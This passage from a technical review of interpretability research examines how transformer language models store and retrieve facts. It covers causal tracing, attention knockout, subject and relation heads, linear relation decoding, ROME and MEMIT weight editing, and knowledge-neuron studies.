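Those models can't have used Ravfogel's solution in its simple form, because their invented people don't have embeddings of their own. The names combine 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames, so about 100 people share each surname, and a surname's embedding can't record where one of them went to university. Because the models have no MLP layers, their attention layers must have combined the parts of each name and at least helped to supply the attributes. Depending on its design and training, a small transformer can store facts in MLP weights, attention weights or embeddings.

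### From one layer to a language model

Ravfogel and colleagues use single-token subjects and relations, fixed attention, and facts that are all equally common and unrelated to one another. Real language models have dozens of layers and handle many subjects whose names take several tokens. For such subjects, they suggest that the sum of attributes may instead form in the middle layers.

They looked for it in five pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, using facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to map the stream vector at the last subject token to the unembedding row for the answer's first token. On a second dataset, drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata and limited to facts the models knew, the probe ranked the right token first in 53–55% of cases at the best layer, compared with 14–18% for always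 guessing the most common answer.

A probe can thus often read the right answer at the subject's position before the model produces it. But the test is correlational, since a probe can read information that the model never uses. Real facts are also easier to guess than random ones. When the subject was a person, the probes' mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the right answer's rank) was 0.69 at the best layer. It was already 0.44 on the input embeddings, where the last subject token carries no information about the rest of the name. Much of that 0.44 presumably comes from guessing common answers and from surnames, which can suggest a country or a language.

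The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 may be more informative, because it suggests that the layers add attributes as the model processes the name, and Geva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. If early MLP layers add "basketball" at "Jordan", they are storing the fact in the ordinary sense, and a later MLP layer or head could then select it as Ravfogel describes. The two accounts would then apply to different depths of the same model. The balance could also vary by subject. If a country's name is a single common token, its embedding could contain many facts about the country, while facts about Michael Jordan have to come from the layers after the embedding.

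## Interventions that follow a fact through a trained model

A probe may find "basketball" in the stream at "Jordan" even if the model never uses it there. To learn what a model uses, researchers change something inside it while it processes a prompt and see whether its answer changes. These experiments provide most of the evidence that attention heads carry and extract attributes and that MLP layers store them.

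### Three ways to intervene on one prompt

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a model given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

*Activation patching* means running the model on two inputs and copying an activation from one run into the other. For example, we could run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", save the stream vector at the last subject token after some layer, and copy it into the same place in the Space Needle run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that vector carried the information that determined the answer.

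*Causal tracing* is a version of patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one activation with its clean value, and the rest of the network computes as usual. If the probability rises to 0.4, say, that activation was enough to bring back much of the answer.

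Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a map of where the model holds information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues used *attention knockout*, which needs no second input. They set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. For example, they can block attention from the final "of" to the subject's positions in layers 20 to 28. If the probability of "Seattle" falls, the prediction depended on information that passes directly between those positions in those layers.

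Restoring an activation tests whether it is enough to bring back the answer, while blocking it tests whether the answer depends on it. The two tests can give different results. If two MLP layers each supply "Seattle", restoring either may recover the answer, but removing just one may change nothing.

### Tracing to the middle MLP layers

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise on the subject reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last subject token, restoring clean activations recovered part of that:

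| What they restored at the last subject token | Average recovery at the best layer |
|---|---|
| The whole stream vector | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs | 1.6 points |

They found a second site at the last position of the prompt, in the late layers, where attention mattered more. This was expected because the prediction comes from the final vector at that position. The effect in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name was new, but it doesn't identify a single layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* explains that, in practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers together, ten of them in the Space Needle example.

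Meng and colleagues then tested whether this recovery depended on the MLP layers. They restored the stream at one layer but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer now had little effect, while restoring a higher layer worked almost as well as before. The natural explanation is that restoring a low layer helps by giving the middle MLP layers the right input, while the higher layers already contain what those MLPs added. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not have this effect.

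Based on its results, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject and that attention in high layers copies this information to the last position. It also conjectures that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

The choice of corruption affects what tracing can find. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the typical variation among embeddings, which produces vectors that match no token the model has read. They report that their results held up under different noise settings, but all these settings corrupt only the subject. The words "is in the city of" reach the later layers intact, so restoring a component that handles only the relation changes nothing, and tracing could miss that component even if it is essential.

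Researchers also usually keep only prompts that the model completes correctly, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee recall. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) uses the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model could answer "Sweden" because it has learned where the author was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. Adding noise to the name would disrupt both ways of reaching the answer, and a trace averaged over many prompts would mix cases of recall with guesses based on the name.

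### How the attribute reaches the last position

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of facts that Meng's team assembled.

The researchers first blocked the last position from reading earlier ones. They blocked several layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because blocking a layer can't stop information that crossed between the positions in an earlier one. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

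To see what the subject's position contained, they applied the unembedding to the stream there and took the top 50 tokens. They counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL" and "quarterback". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". The measure therefore counts loose associations along with facts.

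Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the last subject token reduced the share of words related to the subject in GPT-2 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that the model needs its early MLP layers to build a description of the subject.

The small effect of removing attention is harder to interpret because later components sometimes compensate for a removed one, which is called *self-repair*. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle", and a later head adds 2 more than usual when the first is removed. The logit falls by only 1, so the test understates the first head's contribution. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in factual recall and named it the hydra effect. Normalisation can cause some of it even when no head acts as a backup, since removing a component can scale up everything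 that remains. A large drop after an ablation is therefore more informative than a small one.

Geva and colleagues next looked for where the answer first appears. In GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention-layer figure to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the non-subject positions lowered it to 31.5%, so extracting the answer depends on both.

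When the researchers applied the unembedding to the stream at the subject just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. In the attention layer's output, it ranked first. They conclude that attention does more than pass along an answer that already ranked first. But the heads' weights needn't hold the fact, because an MLP layer might have written the attribute along a direction that the heads read and the unembedding doesn't.

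In another of their experiments, they gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from early in the network, and extraction fell by up to half, so the heads do rely on what intermediate layers add. However, they also found subject-to-attribute mappings in 150 of GPT-2's heads, some of which held hundreds of them. The same model probably stores facts in both the intermediate layers and the heads.

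### Contributions that add up

As the algebra of attention heads showed, a single head reading "Jordan" can't choose between his sport and his birthplace. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda showed how a model can still get the right answer. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Fact: Kobe Bryant plays the sport of". They split each head's direct contribution to the logits by the tokens the head was reading.

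*Subject heads* get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They raise the scores of particular attributes of the subject, whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". *Relation heads* are the reverse, and raise the scores of many sports or many countries regardless of the subject. *Mixed heads* draw on both the subject and the relation and have both effects. MLP layers also raise the scores of answers of the right type.

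With invented numbers, the logits might look like this:

| | basketball | NBA | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head adds | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head adds | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Neither head's output is enough to identify the answer alone, but "basketball" is the only token that both promote. This resembles the construction without MLP layers that Nichani and colleagues proved could work.

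To test whether relation heads depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few with activations from other prompts. On average, this didn't reduce performance, though preliminary results suggest that the heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The evidence is limited because the facts came from a small handwritten set, a prompt counted as correct if the answer was among the top ten tokens, and direct attribution leaves out whatever a head contributes through later layers. Still, the finding changes what "extraction" means, because part of the selection happens after the heads read from the residual stream, when their contributions add up in it.

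*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a different sequence. The main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 225 prompts like "As we all know, the capital of France is". Reading the last position with the logit lens, the researchers found that the country's name became prominent at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. They then replaced each head's output with its average over prompts about different countries. The two heads with the largest effect were L9H8 (layer 9, head 8) and L10H0. Both attend to the country and copy its name to the last position.

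On this account, the model first moves "France" to the last position, where a late MLP layer looks up "Paris". Meng and colleagues instead place the lookup before the move.

To find out what the MLP layers do, Lv and colleagues approximated each layer's output as a weighted sum of the head outputs and the incoming stream, plus a fixed vector. In layer 9, L9H8 had a small positive weight (0.08), while most other heads had negative weights, as low as −0.64. The layer thus partly cancelled those heads' outputs and left L9H8's almost unchanged. In deeper layers, the fixed vector pushed the stream towards the capital.

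But a vector that is the same for every country can't record which capital belongs to which country. If adding it to "France" gives "Paris", the two names' vectors must already be related, or another component must have supplied the link. That component could be head L9H8, whose output matrix turns some countries into their capitals even when its input is just the country's embedding. These results are therefore clearer evidence that heads pass on the subject than that MLP layers store the answer. This is also an easy example, because a well-known country's embedding may already contain the answer.

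### When a linear map can read the answer

If heads did all the extraction, with fixed attention, the path from the subject's vector to the answer would be linear apart from normalisation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested how close it comes, mainly in GPT-J. For each of 47 relations, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

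final vector ≈ βWs + b

where s is the stream at the last subject token in an intermediate layer. They didn't fit W to the right answers. They calculated how the model's final vector responds to small changes in s, and averaged the result over eight examples. The constant β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

For almost half of the relations, this formula gave the same top token as the whole model for more than 60% of new subjects. It did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding instead of an intermediate layer, which fits the idea that early layers add the attributes. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method tested matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The failures were concentrated in relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues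 suggest that there may be too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly.

They also used the map in reverse. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To get "guitar", the answer for Cat Stevens, they calculated the change in s that the map associates with that difference:

change in s = W⁻¹ (final vector for "guitar" − final vector for "trumpet")

They replaced the exact inverse with a more stable approximation. Adding this change to the stream at "Davis" often switched the model's answer, and for the relations they examined in detail it worked about as well as inserting Cat Stevens's whole vector. This is good evidence that many relations have a nearly linear readout that affects the model's output. It doesn't show that attention heads alone retrieve the fact, because W summarises everything after the chosen layer, including any MLP layers that respond almost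 linearly.

Changing an activation along only selected directions can switch on a pathway that the model never normally uses, a risk that replacing the whole vector avoids. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 for landmarks in Seattle and −1 for landmarks in Paris, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but a negative value would make the model answer "Paris". The Space Needle's vector is (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower's is (−1, 0). Replacing the Space Needle's whole vector with the Eiffel Tower's doesn't affect the answer, since the second entry stays at 0. But replacing only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (0, −1), and the model answers "Paris". We might then wrongly conclude that the diagonal stores the city.

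Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion and found cases in real models, including for factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how the earlier team trained and evaluated its patches. The dispute matters less for the tracing and knockout experiments, which replace or remove whole outputs. For edits like the one to Miles Davis, comparing the edit with the full swap is a useful check, but it can't rule out that the edit reaches the same answer by an unusual route.

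### Other architectures

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and models like it. Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the tests on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts per model, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). The models included Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and smaller DeepSeek models built on both.

When they restored activations after adding noise to the subject, early MLP layers had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models, as Meng's team had found. In Qwen models, early attention layers at the last subject token also had large effects. DeepSeek models resembled whichever family they were built on. Choe and colleagues then restored the stream while freezing one layer at its corrupted value, choosing the layer where the effects were most concentrated. This reduced the recovery by:

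| Model | Freezing attention | Freezing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this test, the MLP layers matter most in all four models. In a third test, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention layers greatly reduced this count in the Qwen models. They consider this test more reliable because information can bypass a single frozen attention layer, and they conclude that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention.

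I would hesitate to go that far, so to speak, and an earlier result suggests why.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that the earliest attention layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect in GPT-J, but further tests with frozen layers suggested that attention wasn't an important route for recalling the fact. These early layers were probably recognising names made up of several tokens, and the same could be true in Qwen. If no head carries information from "Michael" to "Jordan", the MLP layers receive the wrong key, and recall fails regardless of where the fact is stored. Repeating the test with single-token subjects would help show whether Qwen's early attention layers store the fact or only help recognise the name.

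The differences don't consistently follow model families either. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoring activations pointed to MLP layers, but removing them pointed to attention. One of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues examined tokenization and architecture as possible causes but did not settle the question.

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares two interventions at the last position of the prompt in GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. One sets a layer's output to zero, and the other replaces it with the same layer's output on a different prompt. GPT-2 small correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Swapping in the first MLP layer's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from the top prediction to 95th. Across 500 pairs of prompts, swapping this layer had a larger effect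 than swapping any other attention or MLP layer, although three standard measures of importance ranked it between 9th and 13th out of 24.

The swap did much less damage when the two prompts shared a relation, while sharing a subject made little difference. The pattern was reversed for the attention layer at layer 9, and the most important head in the late layers was again L9H8. This matches the order that Geva's team found, in which the relation reaches the last position before the subject does. However, at the first layer, the stream at the last position contains little beyond the last token, so the early effect may come mainly from changing the prompt's last word from "by" to "in". In Qwen, the first attention layer had the largest effect instead. Since all the interventions were at the last position, they can't show where either model looks up the subject.

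### Heads that change roles during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed 160 facts through 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers. Patching every snapshot would have taken too much computation, so they traced each prediction backwards through the network, keeping only connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. This method also avoids the problem of self-repair, because it removes nothing from the model. But it measures contributions without testing what happens when they change.

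The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423. At first, nearly all active heads contributed to every kind of token. Heads specific to one relation increased from 8 to 78, and heads specific to one fact from 11 to 99. Accuracy reached 80% on facts about places after about 100 billion tokens of training, and on facts whose answer is a person's name after about 290 billion.

The fact-specific heads changed often. Of all the heads that had this role in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only about a fifth had it in both. This is less surprising given that the last snapshot came after 838 billion tokens and the finished model had trained on 2.7 trillion. Still, it suggests that a model can keep recalling facts while the heads it uses to do so change.

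MLP layers looked much more stable, and most of them contributed to all kinds of tokens throughout. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect their method, which treated each MLP layer as one unit. A unit with thousands of neurons will seem general even if each neuron is specialised, so the comparison is weak evidence that facts stay in the same MLP weights.

### Recall against copying

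Most of the prompts discussed so far didn't contain the answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) put a false answer into the prompt to see whether the model would copy it or recall the true one. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used 10,000 prompts that the model completed correctly without the false statement.

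GPT-2 small gave the false answer 96% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B about 70%. In GPT-2 small, a few heads, including L10H0, read the word "Google" and promoted it. Lv's team also found L10H0 passing on the names of countries. The same head can therefore help both to recall facts from the weights and to retrieve them from the context, so we can't tell which is happening just from finding it active.

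Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, favoured the true answer. They also attended to "Google" and lowered its score, whereas we might have expected them to read "iPhone" and extract "Apple". Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share to 50%. In Pythia, changing three attention weights raised the share from 30% to 50%.

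Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* that these heads suppress copying in general rather than specifically promoting facts, so strengthening them can also suppress a true answer. If a prompt correctly stated that Apple developed the iPhone, the heads could work against "Apple" just as they worked against "Google". Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' behaviour depends on the subject area, especially in larger models. The experiment by Ortu and colleagues therefore shows a way to weaken copying so that the model gives a recalled answer, if it has one, but shows little about how the model recalls that answer.

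*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested GPT-2 and Pythia with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". It found that how often a country appeared in the training data influenced whether the model kept to what it had learned.

A model seems to recall a stored fact even when it copies a false answer from the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J nearly 12,000 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time. When they applied their linear map for the relation to the stream at the last mention of the subject, the top answer was correct 54% of the time and the correct answer was in the top three 71% of the time. The stream at "England" often still contained enough information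 to produce "London", even though the output at the last position followed the prompt.

In long prompts, copying depends on a small set of heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text, asked about it, and looked for heads that attended to each word of the hidden sentence as the model repeated it. Fewer than 5% of heads did this consistently, and the researchers called them retrieval heads. Removing them made models miss the sentence and invent answers, but removing random heads did little harm. Performance fell much less on tasks that models answer from their own knowledge. In the Engram experiments, switching off the tables mainly damaged recall from weights. Both results suggest that retrieval from the prompt and recall from weights rely on partly different components, even if they share some heads.

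### Which claims survive

The claim that attention heads carry and extract facts is well supported in GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. Knockout, patching and direct attribution all support it, and two teams using different methods identified the same head in GPT-2 small. The claim needs some qualification, because the right answer often comes from the sum of several heads and MLP layers, and some relations, such as a company's CEO, don't have a simple linear readout. There is less evidence about individual heads in Llama and Qwen, because the experiments on those models concentrated on the subject's position or on whole layers.

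The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that MLP layers store facts. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and probably in most Llama models, recall depends on the outputs of early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Qwen models need those layers too, but it is unclear whether their early attention stores facts or only combines the tokens of a name. The results also do not rule out storage elsewhere, since some attention heads in GPT-2 and GPT-J contain associations of their own. All the models in the recall experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the largest models in use today.

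An MLP layer's output can also be essential for recalling a fact that its weights don't store. In the small transformers that Ravfogel's team trained, the facts were in the embeddings, but recall still depended on the MLP. Removing the MLP's output would have ruined the answers, and restoring it would have brought them back. Interventions on activations can show that a layer takes part in the lookup, but researchers have to change the layer's weights to test whether those weights hold the fact.

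## Editing facts in the weights

Suppose we alter one matrix in an MLP layer, and the model then completes "Michael Jordan plays" with "baseball" but still recalls everything else correctly. This doesn't establish that the matrix held the old fact, because an edit in one place can also override a fact that the model stores somewhere else. Many researchers have nevertheless used such edits to infer where a network does something.

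### Rank-one editing

After their tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the output matrix W of a single MLP layer. The columns of W are the neurons' output vectors. If k is the list of neuron activations at some position, the layer adds Wk to the residual stream there. ROME treats W as an associative memory that returns the value Wk when given the key k. A key here is a pattern of activity across all the neurons in the layer, whereas in the key-value reading described earlier each neuron had its own key.

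To make a model answer that Michael Jordan plays baseball, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes a key for the subject. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "Michael Jordan", records the layer's activations at "Jordan" and averages them, so that the key doesn't depend much on the preceding words.
2. It searches for a value. Gradient descent finds a vector v that makes the model answer "baseball" if the layer outputs v at "Jordan". The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Michael Jordan is a", which helps to preserve the rest of its description of him. No weights change during this step.
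3. It inserts the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises which activation patterns are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. If we multiply W′ by k, the fraction cancels and the result is exactly v. For another subject with key q, the layer's output changes by

(v − Wk) × (qᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If C were the identity matrix and all keys had the same length, the last factor would be the overlap between the two keys. A player whose key overlapped with Jordan's by 0.05 would get 5% of the change. Dividing by C weakens the update along activation patterns that many other inputs share.

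The formula works for any matrix W, including one that holds no facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that ROME starts from the observation that any linear transformation can be treated as an associative memory. The paper applies the same update to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. So seeing an edited layer return the new value tells us nothing about what it held before. A more informative test is whether the new answer also appears when the prompt is rephrased, and whether the answers for similar subjects stay the same.

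### How well the edits work

Meng's team tested both on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. For GPT-2 XL, they used 7,500 of these and counted how often the new answer became more probable than the old one:

| Method | New answer wins on the edited prompt | New answer wins on rephrased prompts | Similar subjects keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
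| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limits on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning often spread the new answer to other subjects, and limiting the weight changes made the edit fail on many rephrased prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems, but its edits were weaker on rephrased prompts, where the new answer's average lead over the old one fell from 98 percentage points to 63.

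After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit therefore affected more than the word "medicine", although the model made up the details. Its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, didn't change.

Meng and colleagues also tried editing at every combination of layer and token. Generalisation was best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and peaked at the 18th of 48 layers. This roughly matched the average results of causal tracing, and they took it as evidence that those layers store facts.

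ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, calculates a joint update for thousands of keys and spreads it over several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* describes using MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts into GPT-J. The model then answered 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of the rephrased ones correctly, compared with about 26% before the edits. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%, whereas inserting the same facts one after another with ROME reduced it to 0.9%.

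### Tracing a fact and editing it

If ROME works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best at the layer where the model stores that fact. Meng's team had compared tracing and editing results only as averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared them for each fact separately in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

For many of these facts, tracing effects were largest outside layers 4 to 9, the layers ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Even so, ROME achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25.

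At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Much of the variation explained by layer may come from layer 28, the last layer and the only one tested where ROME's average fell below 96%. A lower average is expected there because no later head can carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt.

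ROME succeeded almost everywhere, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on rephrased prompts or similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or other editing methods. They also tried goals other than inserting a false answer, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in success. The relationship was clearest when they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the right answer anyway, which made the editing task resemble tracing.

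### How an edit can override a fact

The second step of ROME helps explain these results. While gradient descent searches for v, the rest of the network runs as usual, including any layer that holds the old fact. The search continues until the new answer is the most likely output, so v can compensate for whatever the other layers contribute.

An edit can succeed in a layer that never held the fact. Suppose layer 9 stores Jordan's sport and adds 4 units along the "basketball" direction at "Jordan". We edit layer 5, and the search finds a v with 10 units along "baseball". A later head copies both to the end of the prompt, and the model answers "baseball" because 10 is more than 4, even though layer 9 still holds the original fact and adds it to the stream. If we edited layer 15, the search could find a v that subtracts 4 units of "basketball" and adds 6 of "baseball", which would also change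 the answer.

Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which many layers could store a given fact but only some do. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers around usually damages it badly, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. This may be less puzzling than it seems, because ROME calculates a separate v for each layer and can fit it to how the later layers will process it.

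An edit also leaves a recognisable pattern in the matrix, because it adds a multiple of the same vector to each row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this pattern can help identify the edited layer, and how to work out the edited relation from the changed matrix. The inserted association is therefore probably not typical of how the model stores what it learned in training.

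### What an edit leaves unchanged

If an edit replaced everything the model had stored about a fact, the model should also give new answers to questions that depend on that fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this by Yao and colleagues. After an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods succeeded on about 50% of such implied facts, compared with about 90% of simple rephrasings of the edited fact.

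This fits the two ways of answering chained questions that Ravfogel's team analysed. A model that first retrieves Humphrey's university and then its city could use the edited fact, but one that had stored "Dublin" directly among his attributes would still answer "Dublin".

Niu and colleagues added two tests, which checked whether an edit still held when they reversed the fact or used a synonym. They used ROME to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, and the model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". Across larger sets of facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, ROME succeeded on at least 96% of the edited prompts but scored much lower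 on the two added tests.

ROME's failure on reversed facts is weak evidence against the idea that it edits stored facts, because models can often recall facts from ordinary training in only one direction too. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could give a person's attributes but couldn't name the person from them. Meng and colleagues had also said that their edits were directional, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

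The synonyms seem to me more of a problem, at least for anyone who expects an edit to replace a whole fact. ROME computes its key from the activations at "toothache", and "odontalgia" produces a different key. Before the edit, the model gave the same advice for all three terms. The edit changed the advice for "toothache" and left whatever produced the other two answers in place.

Repeated edits have the opposite problem of spreading too far. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to insert up to 2,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time. As the edits accumulated, the model increasingly changed its answers about similar, unedited subjects. It also forgot some of the earlier edits, though only about a third as many as with ROME. Overlapping keys would produce both effects, since each update slightly changes the output for every key that overlaps with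 the new one.

### Knowledge neurons

ROME changes the output vectors of a whole layer. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed a more specific hypothesis, that each fact is held by a few individual neurons, which they called *knowledge neurons*. To find these neurons, they gradually raised a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the answer's probability responded along the way. They reported that two to five neurons were enough to locate a relational fact, mostly in the upper layers of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and had little effect on other tokens.

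The small number of neurons comes partly from the method. In their version of it, Niu and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across most prompts for a fact, then adjusted the cutoff until two to five remained. Changing these neurons often doesn't change the answer. Across two models and two sets of facts, the success rate ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%.

Niu's team then applied the method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several" and "various", less probable. It lowered the probability of "scattered" too, which can go with a singular noun but usually appears with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together more than a grammatical rule. However, switching off these neurons reversed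 at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form.

Niu and colleagues argue from these results that MLP layers store patterns of token expression, not knowledge. That conclusion goes further than the experiments, because a layer could hold both grammatical patterns and facts, and finding one doesn't rule out the other. The grammar experiment does show that this method can pick out a few influential neurons even when there is no fact for them to store.

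### Redundant and shared neurons

One reason changing a few neurons often fails could be that other neurons do the same job. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B that could each support the same fact. They grouped neurons by how strongly they were connected, and kept the groups that could produce the right answer with high probability on their own.

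As long as one group remained active, the answer's probability usually fell by less than 20%. Suppressing every group lowered it by about 40–60%. Testing one group at a time would therefore make each look unimportant. Roughly half of the original probability still remained after every group was suppressed, so other parts of the model must have contributed too.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on changed versions of the facts. The neurons whose weights changed most overlapped by about 80% with the redundant groups, compared with about 3% or less for random neurons. This suggests that ordinary training changes facts largely in the same places as those groups. However, training makes its largest changes where they most influence the answer, and methods for finding knowledge neurons also select influential neurons, so some overlap would be likely even if the old fact were stored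 elsewhere.

Other neurons affect many facts without storing any particular one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied 12 relations in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. For each relation, they picked the 3,000 neurons whose activations best distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They counted the outputs of all three matrices in an MLP layer as neurons, so they chose from about 836,000 in the 7B model.

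They then set the chosen neurons to zero and tested the model on subjects they hadn't used to find those neurons. Accuracy fell for most relations, though almost never to zero, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. When they switched off more of a relation's neurons, the model failed on more facts.

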